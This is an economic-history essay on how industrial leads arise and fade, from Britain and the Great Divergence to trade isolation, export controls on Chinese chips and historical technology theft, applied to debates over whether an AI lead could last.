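Firms usually copy a particular product within a few years, but a country's industrial lead can last for decades. To catch up, another country has to master many technologies at once, and it also needs the schools, power supplies and markets that make them worth using. Britain, the first country to industrialise, has unusually good records of how it gained and lost its lead.

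### Britain ahead and overtaken

Britain pulled ahead slowly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts British output per head before the Black Death of 1348 at about $800 in 1990 prices, well below Italy's and Spain's. By the middle of the nineteenth century the figure was around $3,000, and Italy and Spain were far behind. Yet British output per head grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which includes the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry thinks Britain got ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank, whereas growth in Italy and Spain tended to reverse.

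The table gives his figures for output per worker in the United States and Germany, with Britain at 100 in every year.

| Around | US, whole economy | US, industry | Germany, whole economy | Germany, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 90 | 154 | 60 | 92 |
| 1890 | 94 | 164 | 61 | 99 |
| 1910 | 118 | 193 | 76 | 128 |
| 1929 | 139 | 223 | 74 | 97 |
| 1950 | 167 | 244 | 74 | 92 |
| 1973 | 152 | 215 | 114 | 121 |
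| 1990 | 133 | 163 | 125 | 111 |
| 2007 | 128 | 166 | 115 | 105 |

If the ratios changed steadily between these dates, the United States overtook Britain in about 1895 and Germany did so in the mid-1960s. But in industry, American workers already produced over 50% more than British workers in 1870. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, cites Broadberry's earlier finding that American manufacturing was ahead by the mid-nineteenth century, several decades before the American economy as a whole.

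Britain's overall productivity lead in 1870 came from its services and from having few farm workers. Only 22% of its workers were in agriculture, compared with about half in the United States and Germany, and farm workers produced much less than other workers. The Americans and Germans overtook Britain largely by moving people off farms and improving their services. Broadberry adds that British industry may still deserve some of the blame, because manufacturers that failed against foreign competition closed and disappeared from the productivity figures.

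Some technology spread slowly because it did not suit the countries that were behind. Broadberry describes the historian Robert Allen's argument that early British machines saved labour and burned coal, so they were profitable only where wages were high and coal was cheap. Later improvements made them profitable elsewhere, which helped Britain's rivals despite its bans on exporting machinery and on skilled workers emigrating. American machinery used a lot of raw materials and suited long runs of identical goods, which made it less attractive in Europe. This may help explain why America's industrial advantage over Britain was about as large in 2007 as in 1890.

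Britain's growth also slowed. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, output per head had grown by 2% a year for two decades, but it grew by little more than 1% a year after 1873 and by 0.84% between 1899 and 1914. Between the world wars, tariffs and agreements among firms protected inefficient producers, and by 1950 the American lead had reached 67%. The lead narrowed to 28% by 2007, as Britain borrowed from countries that had overtaken it and, from the 1970s, exposed its firms to more competition.

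### Did Britain's share of the world economy rise eightfold?

Forethought uses Britain as a precedent for a country that leads in AI. It claims that Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. It argues that a country with more than half of world output could outgrow all the others combined if it also stopped its technology from spreading.

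The shares below come from Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 25.0% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 22.3% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 8.9% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 19.1% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
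| 1950 | 6.5% | 27.3% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1973 | 4.2% | 22.0% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 21.9% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 11.5% |

Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but most historians date the start of the Industrial Revolution to the second half of the eighteenth century. The share roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870, and rose by about three quarters from 1820 to 1870. A footnote in Forethought's essay gives 1500 and 1900 as the dates for its claim.

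Whether the United States would produce more than half of world output depends on which dates are used to measure Britain's rise. Forethought takes the current ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, about 1 to 3, and multiplies it by the factor by which Britain's ratio grew. The United States would reach 53% of world output with Britain's gain from 1700 to 1870, but only 38% with its gain from 1820 to 1870.

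The multiple also depends on which territories count as British. Maddison's figures for Britain up to 1913 cover the United Kingdom of the time, including all of Ireland. Leaving Ireland out at every date would change the multiple only slightly, since Ireland was much poorer and had fewer people. Adding the empire would change it far more. India alone produced more than Britain in 1870, so including it would more than double Britain's share for that year.

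The early figures are also uncertain. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry says that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". And much of the rise in Britain's share came from population growth rather than better technology. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's population quadrupled while the world's about doubled, and British output per head little more than doubled.

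Robin Hanson argued in *Britain Was Too Small* that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on the world. Maddison's totals support him only for the period after 1820. Britain's share of Western European output doubled from 13% in 1700 to 27% in 1870, mostly before 1820. Between 1820 and 1913 it rose from 22% to 25%, while Western Europe's share of world output rose from 24% to 34%. Once industry had spread to its neighbours, Britain grew at about the same pace as the region.

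### The advantage of backwardness

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrialized late could grow faster than the pioneer had, because it could install the newest machinery without buying the earlier models or repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The further behind it was, the more technology it could borrow and the faster it could grow once it began to industrialize.

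Late starters usually lacked things that Britain had built up gradually, such as private fortunes to invest and experienced factory owners. Gerschenkron thought that successful countries found substitutes for these. In Germany, large banks supplied capital and guidance to industry. In Russia, which was further behind, the state did so with tax money. A country that found no substitute would stay poor, however much technology it could borrow.

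Japan and China later grew as fast as Gerschenkron's theory would predict. By Maddison's figures, Japan's output grew by 9.3% a year between 1950 and 1973, while America's grew by 3.9%. China's grew by 6.8% a year between 1973 and 1998, while America's grew by 3.0%. South Korea, one of the world's poorest countries in the 1950s, also grew very quickly from the 1960s.

Part of this growth was recovery. Broadberry sees Japan's boom of the 1950s and 1960s mainly as a rebound from its wartime collapse. According to The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet*, by 1998 two decades of rapid growth had only returned China's output per head to about 10% of America's, where it had been before the First World War. But recovery cannot explain why Japan's share of world output was almost three times as large in 1973 as in 1913, or why China has continued to catch up since 1998.

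Economists usually credit Japan, South Korea and China with high investment, widespread schooling and strong pressure to export. Japanese and Korean firms licensed foreign technology and then worked hard to master it. The South Korean government gave cheap loans to exporters that met its targets, so a firm that could not make foreign designs work risked losing its funding. China let in foreign companies from the late 1970s and moved hundreds of millions of people out of farming.

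These explanations are easier to find in hindsight. Gerschenkron chose his cases from countries that had industrialised. Many governments in Latin America and South Asia also directed credit to favoured industries, with much poorer results. Schooling is better supported as a general condition for catching up, since most countries below Benhabib and Spiegel's schooling threshold fell further behind, but it can't account for every failure.

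### When a technology arrives but the gap widens

In 1800, Britain's output per head was about 5 times Mali's. Today it is about 25 times as high, adjusted for price differences. The 1800 figure is rough because it is based on estimates for West Africa as a whole. Since then, output per head has grown roughly elevenfold in Britain and about doubled in Mali. The gap widened this much even though Britain's output per head grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's.

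Countries may keep an industrial lead partly because new technology is slow to reach other countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

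Delays in adopting technology have shortened without narrowing the income gap between countries, which suggests that delay is not the main problem. To explain why the gap persisted, Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date when a technology first reaches a country from how intensively people there use it in the long run. A country with a few thousand telephones has adopted the telephone, but it gains much less from it than a country with a telephone in every home.

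Poor countries' delay in adopting new technologies shrank over the two centuries. The internet, for example, reached them only about six years after it reached rich countries. But rich and poor countries grew further apart in how intensively they used new technologies. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the widening income gap to late adoption in the nineteenth century and to less intensive use in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the study, they calculated that these two changes accounted for 80% of the divergence since 1820.

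The income gap can widen even as the delay in adopting technologies shrinks. Suppose new technologies raise the leader's output per head by 2% a year. A follower that adopts each one 50 years late, but then uses it as fully as the leader does, has 37% of the leader's output per head. If the delay falls to 10 years but the follower gets only a third of the leader's benefit from everything it adopts, it has 27%. Its lag in adopting technologies has fallen from 50 years to 10, but its lag in output per head has risen from 50 years to about 65.

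The two measures are much further apart for Mali. Its people use mobile phones, but its output per head is a twenty-fifth of Britain's today and only slightly above Broadberry's estimate for Britain before the Black Death. That puts Mali more than six centuries behind Britain in output per head.

Gregory Clark found a similar pattern in cotton mills in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). He calculated that in 1910 one New England mill worker did as much work as 1.5 British workers or nearly six Indian, Chinese or Japanese ones. Mills around the world could buy much the same machinery, most of it from England. Clark attributed the difference to local culture, because he concluded that technology, management and training did not explain it. Japan's later success shows that whatever held its mills back was not permanent.

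Poverty may also cause low use of technology. A machine that replaces one worker saves less money where wages are low, and people with low incomes buy fewer phones and less electricity. Comin and Mestieri's 80% is therefore a measure of how much of the divergence is associated with differences in the spread of technology, not of how much income a poor country would gain if it were given more machines.

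### The argument over convergence

Economists have argued for four decades over whether poorer countries generally catch up. In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986), William Baumol compared 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979. Output per hour grew fastest where it had been lowest in 1870, and the starting level accounted for 88% of the differences in growth. Baumol acknowledged that the poorest countries did not seem to be catching up.

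Bradford De Long (1988) replied that Baumol's sample almost guaranteed the result, because the countries with good historical data were mostly those that had since become rich. Suppose countries start with incomes of 1 or 4, and half of each group grows fourfold and half sixteenfold. In a sample of only the countries that end with at least 16, all the poor starters grew sixteenfold, while half the richer ones grew only fourfold. The poor countries appear to be catching up only because the sample leaves out the poor starters that grew fourfold.

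De Long instead chose 22 countries that had looked promising in 1870. He dropped Japan and added seven others, including Argentina, Chile and Portugal, and the relationship became much weaker. Allowing for errors in the 1870 data weakened it further. Underestimating starting income makes a country seem both poorer at the start and faster-growing afterwards, which looks like convergence.

Lant Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) compares countries' growth since 1870, including countries with no data for that year. American output per head grew almost ninefold between 1870 and 1990. If a country with $700 per head in 1990 had grown as fast, it would have had only about $80 in 1870, too little to keep its people alive. Very poor countries must therefore have grown more slowly than the United States. Pritchett estimated that the ratio of output per head between the richest and poorest countries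 rose from about 9 to about 45 over the period.

The pattern may have changed recently. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s, mainly because their own growth had accelerated. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, estimated that the proportional income gap was growing by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but shrinking by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, the gap would take about a century to halve.

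Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina (2021) objected that countries may be heading for different long-run levels of income. Ignoring this distorts the estimated speed of convergence, and the distortion can change over time even if each country behaves as before. When they allowed for permanent differences between countries, they found no major change in convergence. Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou (2020) also concluded, from about fifty years of data, that developing countries as a group had not narrowed the gap.

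These findings can be reconciled. A long period of divergence can hide a recent reversal, and the average gap between countries can shrink even if the underlying process of catching up has not changed. The gap did narrow recently in the data that Kremer and his co-authors used, but a decade or two of slow convergence is weak evidence that the trend will continue.

### The White House's second Great Divergence

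Historians call the widening gap between industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another. It accepts that countries have converged over the last 25 years. The paper also makes the government's case for its own programme, quoting President Trump's declaration that America will win the AI race and ending with his policies for winning it.

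The argument is an analogy that depends on three assumptions. AI has to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, today's leads in AI investment and use have to become leads in output, and the gains have to stay mostly in the leading countries. The Council presents the first assumption as a hypothetical. Its evidence for the second includes private AI investment between 2013 and 2024, which was more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union. But investment measures spending rather than output, and a follower can spend less by copying the leaders.

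The Council of Economic Advisers also points out that the economies of Pax Silica members, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year from late 2022 to 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of large rich economies. The partnership was founded only in December 2025, so it cannot have caused that growth. The comparison has the same weakness as Baumol's, because it uses the past growth of a group that formed later.

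The Council limits its analysis to "narrow" AI, which cannot do everything a human can. It lists estimates of how much such AI will raise the level of output, ranging from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. A mid-range estimate, from Goldman Sachs, is a 7% rise in world output over a decade. That is close to the pace at which Britain pulled away from Mali, but to produce a comparable gap, the gain would have to recur every decade for more than two centuries and never reach the follower. Because the estimate is for the whole world, it isn't a forecast of an American advantage.

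The third assumption fits some followers much better than others. The first Great Divergence left Mali far behind, but the United States and Germany industrialised soon after Britain and eventually overtook it. China and the European Union already have the engineers, factories and electricity to use AI on a large scale, so their position is closer to Germany's in 1870 than to Mali's.

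## What isolation costs and why small closed groups fall behind

Britain's export and emigration bans failed to keep its technology from its rivals. A leader that fears the same outcome might try to close itself off more completely. The result depends on whether it stops knowledge only from leaving or also from coming in.

### Hiding ideas and losing them

Suppose a project produces 5 of every 100 new ideas in the world, and everyone else produces the other 95 and shares them. If the project hides its own ideas but can still read everyone else's, it has 100 ideas and they have 95. If it also loses access to theirs, it has 5 and they still have 95.

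| Project's share of new ideas | Secret, but still reading: project vs others | Cut off both ways: project vs others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 vs 95 | 5 vs 95 |
| 30% | 100 vs 70 | 30 vs 70 |
| 50% | 100 vs 50 | 50 vs 50 |
| 60% | 100 vs 40 | 60 vs 40 |

A secretive project is ahead regardless of its size, but an isolated one is ahead only if it produces more than half of all new ideas. Forethought sets a similar condition, in terms of output, for a country to outgrow the rest of the world.

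Secrecy usually also reduces a project's access to other people's ideas. The laser builders whom Collins studied learned from visits and telephone calls, and people are less likely to keep up such contact with a laboratory that tells them nothing in return. Researchers who want credit for their work may also prefer to join other projects. Secrecy puts a project ahead only while it hides more ideas than it misses, so the project with 5 ideas falls behind once it misses more than 5 of the others' 95.

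The example probably understates the harm of isolation, because it only adds ideas up, while many inventions combine older ones. Five ideas can form 10 pairs, and 95 can form 4,465. On the other hand, the example assumes that the others share everything. If they hoard ideas too, as in Kokotajlo's model, the isolated project competes with several small pools of ideas instead of one big one.

### What the loss of trade costs

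A country that isolates itself also gives up foreign goods, and economists have a simple formula for that part of the cost. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a large class of trade models give the same answer, although they disagree about why countries trade. If h is the share of its spending that a country devotes to domestic goods, moving to autarky costs it

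share of real income lost = 1 − h^(1/e)

Here e is the trade elasticity, taken as a positive number. It is roughly the percentage by which imports fall, relative to purchases of domestic goods, when the cost of trading rises by 1%. With h = 0.7 and e = 5, the loss is about 7%.

| Domestic share of spending | e = 10 | e = 5 | e = 2 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7% |
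| 0.7 | 3.5% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 29% | 50% |

The elasticity matters because the value of a given volume of imports depends on how well domestic goods can replace them. When domestic goods are nearly as good, people buy imports to save a little money and would lose little without them, but the same volume is worth much more when domestic goods are poor substitutes.

The top row shows the domestic share of the United States in 2000. Arkolakis and his co-authors took elasticities of 5 to 10 from earlier studies, and with these the American loss is only 0.7% to 1.4% of income.

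Using a single elasticity for all goods can understate the loss from autarky, because some goods are much harder to replace than others. Suppose a country buys 70% of its goods at home. If the elasticity is 5 for all of them, the loss from autarky is 7%. Now suppose a tenth of the country's spending goes on something like advanced chips, which have an elasticity of 1, and it makes only 10% of those itself. If the other figures stay the same and people go on spending a tenth of their income on chips, the loss rises to 24%.

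The loss from isolation is larger when factories use imported inputs, because a factory cut off from them becomes less productive, and so do the factories that buy from it. If inputs bought from other firms make up half of all production costs, the exponent in the formula doubles and the loss in the original example rises from 7% to 13%.

For 2008, the simple formula gives an average loss of 4.4% across a group of countries. Treating each sector separately raises the average to about 15%, and adding purchased inputs raises it to about 27%. For the United States, which depends less on trade than most countries, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report estimates between 2% and 8%.

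Part of the increase comes from assuming that people spend a fixed share of their income on each type of good, whatever its price. Taken literally, this implies that losing a good the country cannot produce at all does infinite harm. Real buyers would eventually do without it or find something else, but that can take a long time when the missing item is one step in a long chain of production. Forethought asks readers to imagine that the United States could not make more chips until it had rediscovered everything learned by ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

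The same problem weakens Kokotajlo's claim that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the world of 1910. The German army of 1939 needed fuel, steel and munitions in amounts that the industry of 1910 might not have been able to supply. Its tanks could have run out of fuel unless Germany won very quickly or rebuilt its supply chain within a year or two.

### What the loss of ideas adds

None of these figures includes the gains from foreign knowledge. Andrés Rodríguez-Clare tried to add them. His *Trade, Diffusion, and the Gains from Openness* (2007) uses a model in which countries exchange goods and ideas. For a small country with about 1% of world output, he calculated that trade alone was worth 13% to 24% of income, while openness to both was worth 206% to 240%.

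Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, assumed that people get ideas partly from the foreign goods and producers they encounter through trade. In their preferred version of the model, the gains from trade are more than twice as large as they are without this learning.

In both results, losing ideas can do more harm than losing goods, but the size of the effect depends on how fast ideas are assumed to travel, as in the gap equation. Direct evidence is scarce because few modern market economies have been fully isolated. The Allied boycott of German and Austrian scientists after the First World War is one case where researchers could study the loss of ideas separately. For the loss of goods, there are two good natural experiments from the nineteenth century.

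### The American embargo

In December 1807, Britain was at war with France and was seizing American ships and sailors. President Thomas Jefferson asked Congress to stop American ships from sailing to foreign ports. He hoped the loss of trade would force Britain to change its policy. The embargo lasted 14 months. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate its cost.

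Smuggling was limited, and exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million. Farmers could no longer sell abroad, so the domestic prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by about 27% on average. Imported goods became about 33% more expensive as stocks ran down.

Irwin starts by valuing the trade of 1807 at embargo prices. That year's imports would have cost $113 million, while the exports and shipping services that paid for them would have earned only $66 million. Americans would have lost the difference, $47 million, if trade had stopped completely and nobody had changed what they made or bought. Some imports still arrived, and people switched to other goods, which Irwin estimates reduced the loss to $33 million. That is 4.9% of national output, with a range of 4.2% to 5.5%, at a time when exports and shipping earned about 13% of output.

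The uncertainty in the estimate is wider than this range. In a working paper, Irwin (2001) had put the cost at about 8%. Applying the trade-elasticity formula to the embargo, with elasticities from American data of the period, gives a loss between 2.8% and 8.1%.

American manufacturers had little time to replace imports. Philadelphia's workshops made more cloth, glass and soap, but a national index covering larger producers shows almost no change in the industries that competed with imports. Nearly half of imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine that East Coast farmers could not easily produce. The embargo was also too short for the country to fall noticeably behind in technology, so the 5% measures little more than the loss of goods.

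### Japan before and after 1859

For more than two centuries from the 1630s, Japan's rulers kept the country isolated, allowing only a few Chinese and Dutch merchants to trade, under tight restrictions, at Nagasaki. Western warships then forced the country to open. Trade under the new treaties, which capped Japan's tariffs at 5%, began in July 1859.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with free trade. They took the goods that Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, scaled them back to the smaller economy of the early 1850s, and valued them at prices from the years of isolation. Silk and tea, which Japan later exported, were cheap in those years, and the goods it later imported were expensive. The value of the imports minus that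 of the exports is an upper limit on the gain.

The limit was 8% or 9% of Japan's output, although a later summary by Bernhofen and Brown gives about 7%. Almost two thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan produced almost none of either, so their prices before 1859 have to be estimated from the small amounts the Dutch imported.

By the mid-1870s imports were only about 4% of Japan's output. With a domestic share of 0.96 and an elasticity of 5, the simple formula gives a gain of 0.8%. Bernhofen and Brown's figure is an upper limit, so the true gain may lie between the two. But we would expect even a small amount of trade to bring a large gain if the imports were hard to replace.

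Richard Huber had earlier estimated Japan's gain at up to 65%. Bernhofen and Brown reject that estimate partly because his comparison runs into the late 1870s, when Western technology had begun to arrive. They ended their own period before foreign machinery could change Japanese production much, so their figure leaves out what Japan gained from foreign knowledge. They think the longer-term gains from trade were probably much larger.

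Growth rates give a rough idea of how much more Japan gained from foreign knowledge than from trading goods. Over the last century and a half of isolation, its output per head grew by about 0.15% a year. Later in the nineteenth century, after the country had imported technology and invested heavily, it grew by about 1.5% a year. Over 25 years, the first rate raises output per head by 4% and the second by 45%. Opening to foreign knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference, because Japan also replaced its government and rebuilt its institutions after 1868. But even a quarter of the difference would exceed the gain from trading goods.

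### Populations that the sea separated

Over thousands of years, isolation could leave one society with farms and cities and another without either. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) looks at regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and the sea covered the land between them. In its model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, inventions spread within a region, and better technology supports more people. Larger populations therefore grow faster in percentage terms, following the same formula as the superexponential economies in the earlier growth models.

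The model predicts that the largest region will be the most advanced when contact resumes. Around 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Next came Australia, where people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, where hunters and gatherers lacked several tools that people used on the Australian mainland. The population of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

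| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction, people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.03 |

If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank by technology in order of size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

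Those odds are stronger evidence against pure coincidence than for Kremer's explanation. A bigger landmass also has more species of plants and animals to domesticate, so its people might have advanced further even if it had started with no more people. The model predicts only about a sixth of the population density that the Americas had. Kremer gets a closer figure, about 0.2 people per square kilometre, by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

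Britain and Japan show that even occasional contact makes a big difference. Britain fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, but immigrants brought farming in about 4000 BC and metalworking in about 2300 BC. Tasmania had no such visitors. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls the island's isolation the longest known in human history.

### Did Tasmanians forget what they knew?

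Kremer's model explains why a small population would invent slowly, but Tasmanians may also have lost technology. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that over about 8,000 years they probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets, boomerangs and several other things.

He explains this with a model of imperfect copying. In each generation everybody tries to learn a skill from its best practitioner. Most people end up worse than their teacher, but now and then somebody gets lucky and does better. The more people try, the better the luckiest of them is likely to be. Let a measure how far a typical learner falls short, b how widely the results vary, and N the number of learners. The skill of the best practitioner then changes each generation by

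b × (0.58 + ln N) − a

A skill survives if this is zero or more. Simple skills have a low ratio of a to b. A population needs about 620 learners to keep a skill with a ratio of 7, and about 4,500 to keep one with a ratio of 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the simpler skill and gradually lose the harder one. Contact with a larger population would prevent the loss by adding people to learn from.

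*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* adds that small populations can lose complex technology through bad luck, for instance if the few people who know how to make something die before teaching anyone.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for their way of life. People need warm clothes less after an ice age ends, so they stop making the tools for sewing them. Henrich (2006) replied by defending his model and explaining that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge. Some archaeologists have since argued that the wider record doesn't support a link between population size and complex technology, and that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn.

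It is also unclear how much of the missing technology the Tasmanians once had. Archaeologists have found their old bone tools, so they did lose those. The evidence that they lost boomerangs and spear-throwers is weaker, because mainland Australians may have developed or adopted them after Tasmania was separated from the mainland. Kremer notes that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, so their technology was not in steady decline.

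Some evidence from elsewhere supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), groups of 2 to 16 people learned to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. But ten societies is a small sample, and a computer game lasts minutes rather than generations.

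The Tasmanians missed thousands of years of other people's inventions, which is enough to explain why they fell behind even if Henrich is wrong about forgetting. Forgetting would be a further danger for a small closed group. Writing protects modern groups from much of it, but they can still lose a specialist's tacit knowledge if the specialist leaves without training a successor.

### China's chip industry under export controls

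China is a current example of partial isolation. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and ASML has never been allowed to sell it the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. These few goods are very hard to replace. Most ideas still get through, because Chinese engineers can read foreign research and hire people with foreign experience, and they can still buy many other tools.

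China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, found a partial substitute in using older machines to print the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than the Taiwanese market leader, TSMC, for its most advanced products, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. If those prices are per wafer, as is usual, each working chip from SMIC cost customers at least four times as much as one from TSMC.

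Practice then lowered the cost. A year later, the newspaper reported that SMIC's yield on the AI chips it made for Huawei had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%. At the same price per wafer, that nearly halves the cost of a working chip. Yields can change quickly, so these figures are a poor guide to costs in late 2026.

Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, links 384 of its own chips, whereas a comparable Nvidia system has 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system did more calculations per second than Nvidia's but used almost four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power can tolerate the extra electricity use, as long as it can make enough chips.

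Some of the apparently domestic substitutes relied on foreign components. In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea in samples of Huawei's leading AI chip. China's output of such chips therefore exceeded what its factories could have made alone.

Replacing the EUV machine itself is taking longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. If the Chinese team succeeds by 2030, it will have been much faster than ASML, but largely because of what its members learned abroad.

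### When a leader can afford isolation

A large bloc loses less from isolation than a small country does. It already makes most of what it buys, and it is more likely to include the makers of goods that are hard to replace. The United States, for example, would have to do without Dutch chipmaking machines unless its bloc included its allies. In the earlier example, a large bloc also loses fewer ideas.

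Forethought suggests that a leading country could also accept a large temporary loss. It imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. Recovery would take about 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, as it has in recent history, but 19 months if advanced AI made output double every year. Forethought thinks it more plausible that the leader would separate gradually, building replacements before it gave up each import, so that its output would grow more slowly but never fall.

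Both versions assume that growth continues at its usual pace after the break, but it may slow if much of it came from foreign ideas. If the other countries keep trading with one another, their output may fall by much less than the leader's, and they will have a head start when the leader has recovered.

Loss of income can also end an isolation policy before it has achieved anything. In 1807 New England's members of the House of Representatives voted 19 to 15 for the embargo. In February 1809 they voted 28 to 1 against keeping it. Merchants had begun to ignore the law, and Britain had not changed its policy.

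A leader with a stock of secret knowledge can stay ahead for a while after cutting itself off. Suppose a project starts its isolation with 100 ideas that nobody else knows, and the world, including the project, produces 100 new ones a year. If the project produces 5 of them, the others gain 90 on it each year and catch up after about 13 months. If it produces 40, its lead lasts five years. That may be long enough for a leader that needs the lead only to finish one task.

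To stay ahead indefinitely, a small closed project would need secret knowledge that speeds up its own research. A project that starts out producing 5 of every 100 new ideas would have to become 19 times as productive just to match the groups producing the other 95. An AI system that can do most of the project's research might be enough, but only if nobody else gets a similar system in the meantime.

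## Case histories of stolen technology

A follower that can't buy or quickly rediscover a leader's technology may steal it. The theft saves the time between when the follower's copy worked and when the follower would have succeeded alone. Nobody can observe the second date, so historians estimate it from what the follower already knew and what delayed its work after it had the secrets.

### British spinning machines in America

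From 1718 Britain punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and in 1774 it banned exports of equipment for making cotton and linen. Parliament repealed the restrictions on skilled workers in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. In 1786 Massachusetts paid two Scottish mechanics to build models of British spinning machinery, and mechanics from Rhode Island copied the models. The merchant Moses Brown bought some of these copies but couldn't get them to spin yarn profitably.

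Samuel Slater had apprenticed for more than six years in an English mill owned by a former partner of Arkwright's. He sailed for New York in 1789, hiding his trade and carrying no drawings. In January 1790 he joined Brown, judged the machines useless and began rebuilding them with local woodworkers and ironworkers. Even Slater had trouble with the carding machine, which combs the cotton before spinning, until he corrected the angle of its wire teeth. By December the mill was spinning yarn.

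Americans had worked from the models for about three years without success, but Slater had the skill to solve the problem in 11 months. However, one skilled man couldn't transfer a whole industry. At the end of 1809 American cotton mills had about 31,000 spindles, according to Treasury secretary Albert Gallatin. A British survey two years later counted more than 4 million in Britain.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

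The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In October 1941, Soviet spies sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), explains that nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project almost a year later.

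The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He reported that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which ruled out the simplest type of bomb. The Soviet physicists had no plutonium, so they couldn't have measured this themselves. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, decided to copy it because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly.

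Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues about the spies. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and they did the research themselves, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The physicist Rudolf Peierls noted in The New York Review of Books that the few who saw Fuchs's description had to check everything in it, because it might have been unreliable. Checking it used up some of the time the theft had saved.

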